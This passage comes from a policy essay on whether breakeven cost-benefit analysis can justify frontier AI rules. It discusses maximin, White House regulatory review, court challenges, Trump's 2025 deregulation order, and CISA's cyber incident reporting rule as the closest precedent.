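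A limit on risk can be applied without putting a dollar value on a catastrophe or estimating what a rule costs, but it requires an estimate of total risk accurate enough to show whether a model exceeds the limit. Breakeven analysis can use a rough range. Koessler and colleagues think current estimates are too unreliable for companies to base decisions on them alone, and worry that a strict limit would encourage companies to produce low estimates. They suggest using the limit to work out which capabilities would make a model too dangerous without further safeguards, then testing for those capabilities. Someone also has to decide how much risk is acceptable, and they consider regulators the most legitimate people to make that decision.

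Cost-effectiveness analysis finds the cheapest way to reach a given goal. Druzin and colleagues point out that the 1992 Rio Declaration, an influential statement of the precautionary principle, calls for "cost-effective measures" and does not require a test of whether the benefits exceed the costs. In the example of the three testing rules, the light version costs about $6 million for each percent of the risk it removes, the standard version $20 million and the strict version $46 million. If the goal is to remove 10 percent, legislators should choose the standard version. They need neither p nor L, so people who disagree completely about the danger can agree on the ranking. But they do need to estimate how much of the risk each rule removes, whereas breakeven analysis only requires them to judge whether it removes enough. They also need a reason for choosing 10 percent, which cost-effectiveness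 analysis cannot provide.

The maximin rule ignores probabilities and chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In an example Sunstein borrows from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, you either get $100 or get shot under one option, and either get $50 or a slap on the wrist under the other. If you know nothing about the odds, it makes sense to take the second option, since you give up at most $50 to avoid the risk of being shot.

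In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) calls the rule a terrible idea for regulation in general, but he finds it attractive in four situations. In two, the worst outcome is either fairly likely or so bad that ordinary cost-benefit analysis would support preventing it anyway. The other two are fat tails and cases where nobody can assign probabilities. Even in those cases, he worries about giving up very large benefits. In a 2024 article, he says that maximin makes most sense when one option has a much worse worst case than the other, the possible gains are not very different, and choosing safety does not cost too much.

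A reporting rule meets these conditions fairly well, because it costs about $10 million a year and leaves developers free to release their models. The wait does not clearly meet them, because it could cost $100 billion and delay lifesaving medicine. If a careless rival took the lead, the worst case could also be as bad as the one the wait was supposed to prevent. Sunstein also imagines a society that faces up to a thousand possible catastrophes and spends so much on preventing the first few that it has nothing left for more ordinary dangers.

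Maximin needs no probabilities, but it needs a rough idea of how much worse one outcome is than another, and what people would give up to avoid the worse one. It also needs a list of realistic worst cases. Gardiner would include only credible threats, so people who disagree about whether AI could kill everyone will also disagree about whether to include it.

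## Would agencies, courts and legislatures accept the argument?

A federal agency that used breakeven analysis to defend a frontier AI rule would have to persuade White House reviewers and probably a court. White House guidance recommends the method, which would help the agency. Legislatures, which have made nearly all the frontier AI rules so far, don't have to show that a law is worth its cost.

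### What the White House asks of agencies

US agencies have had to assess the costs and benefits of their major rules since 1993, as Robinson explains in *Guidance Is Not Enough*. The duty comes from President Clinton's Executive Order 12866, under which agencies may adopt a rule only if its benefits justify its costs. Agencies don't have to put a dollar figure on every benefit, because the order allows for benefits that are hard to quantify.

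An agency must do a full analysis only if the rule's effect on the economy is at least $100 million a year. President Biden raised this threshold to $200 million in 2023, and President Trump lowered it back to $100 million in January 2025. Both costs and benefits count toward the threshold. A $10 million reporting rule would therefore avoid a full analysis unless the agency claimed that the rule prevented $100 million a year in expected losses. This gives the agency a reason to say little about benefits.

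The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, part of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), reviews each significant rule before the agency can publish it. Its reviewers work from Circular A-4. In a memo about the 2003 circular, OMB warned agencies that it might return a rule because of problems with the analysis.

An agency can also reverse the circular's breakeven question and ask how large the unquantified costs could be before the rule stopped being worthwhile. This version suits the cost of delay. Suppose a testing rule costs $200 million a year and cuts an expected annual loss of $10 billion by a tenth, a benefit of $1 billion a year. The rule is still worthwhile if the delays it causes cost less than $800 million a year. If each day of delay costs $1.4 billion, the illustrative figure used earlier, the rule could delay a new generation of models by about 14 hours a year before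 it stopped being worthwhile. If the new models were worth a tenth as much, the limit would be almost six days.

Federal guidance has also covered catastrophes directly. A proposed rule from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Reporting Requirements* (2024), quotes the circular's advice for cases where an agency knows roughly how bad a catastrophe would be but not how much a rule would change its probability. The advice is, in effect, to calculate the breakeven risk reduction. CISA published its proposal after the White House revised the circular in 2023, but the calculation fits the 2003 version equally well.

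The 2003 and 2023 versions of OMB's Circular A-4 both recommend breakeven analysis. President Trump ordered a return to the 2003 version in January 2025, but the change affects the inputs more than the method.

OMB points out that the 2003 circular requires a formal probability analysis for rules with an impact of more than $1 billion. That would apply to the $2 billion security rule and the $100 billion wait, but experts can't agree on the probabilities. However, when the science is too uncertain to estimate them, the circular allows an agency to present separate scenarios without saying how likely each one is. A table of breakeven shares at several baseline risks fits that description fairly well.

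### A limit on costs, whatever the benefits

Under a deregulation order that President Trump signed on January 31, 2025, a rule can pass a breakeven test and still not go ahead. For every new rule, an agency must identify at least ten existing ones to repeal, and the savings from the repeals must offset the new rule's cost. The budget office also limits the total cost of each agency's new rules every year. Benefits don't count toward either requirement, so a testing rule that prevented $10 billion of expected losses would use up as much of the limit as one that cost the same and prevented nothing.

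The repeals can also change the threshold. Suppose an agency offsets a $200 million testing rule by repealing ten rules that together cost $200 million a year and provide $300 million of benefits. The repeals save $200 million in costs but give up $300 million in benefits, so the testing rule has to prevent $300 million of expected losses for the package to break even. If the baseline chance of a $10 trillion loss is 0.1 percent, the share of that risk the testing rule must eliminate rises from 2 to 3 percent. If the ten rules provided no benefits, the package would break even without any safety benefit. But if the agency would have repealed them anyway, it can't credit the savings to the testing rule.

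The order exempts rules that concern national security and homeland security. The Commerce Department's 2024 reporting proposal might have qualified, because it relied on the Defense Production Act. A rule to stop AI agents from losing bank customers' money probably would not qualify.

A milder version of the policy in Trump's first term, which required two repeals for each new rule, seems to have had modest effects. Officials told the Government Accountability Office that eight of the nine deregulatory actions it asked about from that period would probably have happened anyway. But the Coast Guard set aside 13 projects that would otherwise have gone forward.

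### Laws that never face the test

Congress and state legislatures can pass laws without comparing costs and benefits, so lawmakers who want a breakeven analysis have to ask for one. The Congressional Budget Office estimates what a bill would cost the federal government and identifies large costs for companies, but it doesn't weigh those costs against the benefits. California's legislative committees looked mainly at what SB 53 would cost the state.

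The test can still apply later if a law leaves important details to an agency. California agencies must prepare a standardized assessment of costs, benefits and alternatives for any rule with an economic impact above $50 million in a year. The state's cost estimates for its privacy rules came from one of these assessments. SB 53 sets out developers' duties in the law itself, so they took effect without such an assessment.

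The European Commission prepared an impact assessment for its 2021 draft of the AI Act, as it does for its major proposals. Lawmakers added the duties on general-purpose models during later negotiations, so the assessment did not cover them. In Britain, the Treasury's guidance on appraising policies uses the term "switching value" for the value an estimate would have to reach to change the decision. A breakeven share is a switching value for a rule's effectiveness.

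A federal agency may also have no choice about whether to regulate. If Congress ordered it to issue a testing rule, the agency would have to issue one even if the breakeven analysis did not support it. The analysis could still affect how strict the rule was.

### How often review stops a rule

White House reviewers seldom reject a rule outright. According to Susan Dudley, a former head of the review office, agencies withdraw about 6 percent of the rules they submit, and the office returns fewer than 1 percent. Many of the analyses are thin. Caroline Cecot and Robert Hahn examined 167 major rules from 2015 to 2018 and found that agencies had quantified at least some of the costs and some of the benefits for only 37. The review office has about 50 staff, and the president's preferences usually prevail when they conflict with its analysis.

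How the office behaves therefore depends on the president. Under George W. Bush, it sent back 14 rules with public letters in 2001 alone, which it had rarely done under Clinton. A president who supported an AI rule would probably accept a qualitative analysis, while one who opposed the rule could cite the same analysis as a reason to reject it.

Opponents challenge most large rules in court, and judges can strike down any that are "arbitrary and capricious". Judges have generally asked whether an agency gave a reason for each choice, and have deferred to the agency where reasonable people disagree. In a 2013 case, investment companies complained that the Commodity Futures Trading Commission had not quantified how much its data collection would help prevent financial crises. A federal appeals court upheld the rule and said that the law did not require agencies to "measure the immeasurable".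 An AI reporting rule would be in much the same position because it would also collect information to prevent a rare disaster.

Agencies do lose when they don't explain themselves. In 2011 the same court threw out a Securities and Exchange Commission rule on how shareholders nominate directors, partly because the commission had neither estimated some of the costs nor explained why it couldn't. Sunstein, who once ran the White House review office, considers a $600 million rule that would reduce the risk of a financial crisis by an unknown amount. He thinks the agency would be wise to include a breakeven analysis, but that a court should not require one.

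Cost-benefit review alone would probably not stop a frontier AI rule, but the evidence for this is weak. It comes from rules on other subjects, and much of it is the impressions of a few lawyers and former officials, who don't always agree. Judges also vary. Agencies typically win about 70 percent of challenges to their rules, but by July 2019 the first Trump administration had lost nearly 90 percent, according to Richard Revesz and Michael Livermore.

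In June 2024, in *Loper Bright*, the Supreme Court ended the doctrine that judges should defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. An agency that wanted to regulate AI under an old statute would now have a harder time persuading a court that the statute allowed it. A breakeven analysis could not help with that, because the dispute would be about the agency's legal powers rather than its economics. President Trump has since extended White House review to previously exempt independent agencies, such as the Securities and Exchange Commission. Because his administration wants fewer rules, the main obstacle to a federal AI mandate is getting an agency to propose one.

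### The closest precedent

In 2022 Congress ordered CISA to write a rule requiring companies in critical infrastructure, such as energy and health care, to report serious cyber incidents. Under CISA's 2024 proposal, about 316,000 organizations would have to report an incident within 72 hours and a ransom payment within 24 hours. The agency estimated the cost at $2.6 billion over 11 years, or about $245 million a year, with a range of $225 million to $415 million.

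Most of the cost to industry comes from reading the rule. CISA assumed that 12.9 million organizations would spend some time working out whether it applied to them or what it required, at a cost of about $940 million in the first two years. Writing the reports would cost only about $10 million a year. A frontier AI rule would avoid most of the reading cost because it would cover so few companies. The government's costs would be harder to avoid. CISA expects to need $116 million a year for the staff and technology to receive, analyze and share the reports, while California expects to spend a few million dollars on SB 53.

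CISA described the benefits in words, saying that early reports would let it warn other organizations about an attack and help software companies fix the weakness behind it. It had evidence for one step in this process, a finding by the security company Bitsight that a CISA alert made organizations almost five times as likely to fix a weakness quickly. An agency regulating AI would want similar evidence, such as data on how often developers change a model after an outside warning.

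The proposal discusses breakeven analysis but never calculates a threshold. It notes that cyber incidents are far more common than the terrorist attacks for which the Department of Homeland Security has used the method. It asks the public for the missing inputs: what a serious incident costs, how many happen each year, and how much early warning would help. It suggests $52 million as a possible loss per incident. Only 5 percent of the losses in a set of 1,893 recorded incidents exceeded that figure. The table shows how many incidents the rule would have to prevent to break even at the losses CISA mentions.

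| Loss per incident | Where the figure comes from | Incidents to prevent each year |
|---|---|---|
| $266,000 | Typical recorded incident | 920 |
| $25 million | Average recorded incident | 10 |
| $52 million | 95th percentile | 5 |
| $82 million | Median for extreme incidents that interrupted business | 3 |

The rule covers 316,000 organizations and would need to prevent only five incidents a year. But the records contain fewer than ten incidents a year that cost more than $52 million, so the rule might have to prevent about half of them. Many incidents go unrecorded, which is one reason Congress wanted the rule.

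The breakeven share depends just as much on which losses the analyst counts. At an average of $25 million each, the recorded incidents cost about $4.7 billion a year, and the rule would have to prevent about 5 percent of that to break even. *CIRCIA* (Jaikaran 2024), a briefing for Congress, mentions the rule's cost alongside an estimate that cybercrime would cost the United States more than $450 billion in 2024. Against that total, the rule would have to prevent only about 0.05 percent. But the larger total presumably includes many crimes, such as frauds against individuals, that reports from power companies would do little to stop, so it probably makes the rule look like a better bargain than it is.

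CISA has still not issued the final rule, which was legally due in October 2025. At public meetings CISA held in June 2026, many participants urged it to cover fewer organizations, and several warned that a loose definition of an incident would bring in too many unimportant reports (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026, *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*). Officials kept asking participants for specific wording and objective criteria. The final version went to the White House on October 1, 2026, and was still under review on November 10 (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*).

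The missing threshold does not seem to have caused the delay. Congress had already required a rule, so the arguments were about who should report and what they should say. An agency that proposed an AI rule without such a requirement would have to make a stronger case for having a rule at all.

### What an agency would have to write down

An agency proposing a $200 million testing rule would begin by calculating how much risk the rule must remove to break even. It would have to measure the risk that remains under state laws and companies' voluntary commitments, and count only the costs that the new rule adds. It could then report that the rule must remove 2 percent of the risk if a $10 trillion catastrophe has a 0.1 percent chance each year, and 20 percent if the chance is 0.01 percent. The agency needs to give a reason for each input, because judges look for those reasons. Using the government's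 standard discount rates and value of a statistical life would avoid some needless arguments. The agency should also state how much delay the rule could cause before it stopped being worthwhile.

Next, the agency would need to show that a 2 percent reduction is plausible. It could set out the steps from a test result to a working safeguard, with the evidence for each, and admit which step is weakest. It should include unfavorable evidence, such as the laboratory trial in which AI gave novices no measurable help, because opponents will raise it and a court will expect an answer. For steps without evidence, the agency can say what would have to be true for the rule to break even. In a passage that CISA quotes, Sunstein calls this a conditional justification. It doesn't prove that the rule is worth its cost, but people can challenge the assumptions, and the agency can recheck them as it learns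 more. The agency could promise to repeat the calculation after each new laboratory trial.

Finally, the agency would have to compare the rule with alternatives, such as covering fewer models, starting later, requiring reports without tests, or relying on the companies' voluntary promises. For each stricter version, it should give the extra cost and the extra reduction in risk needed to offset that cost.

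CISA priced several alternatives but skipped this last step. For example, it considered requiring organizations to keep incident records for six months instead of two years, which would have saved them about $27 million a year from 2027. It rejected the idea, saying the saving did not justify the lost benefits, but it never estimated those benefits. A breakeven test would have shown that keeping the records for the extra 18 months would have to prevent one $52 million incident about every two years to justify the cost. Investigators who use such records could have told the agency whether that was realistic.
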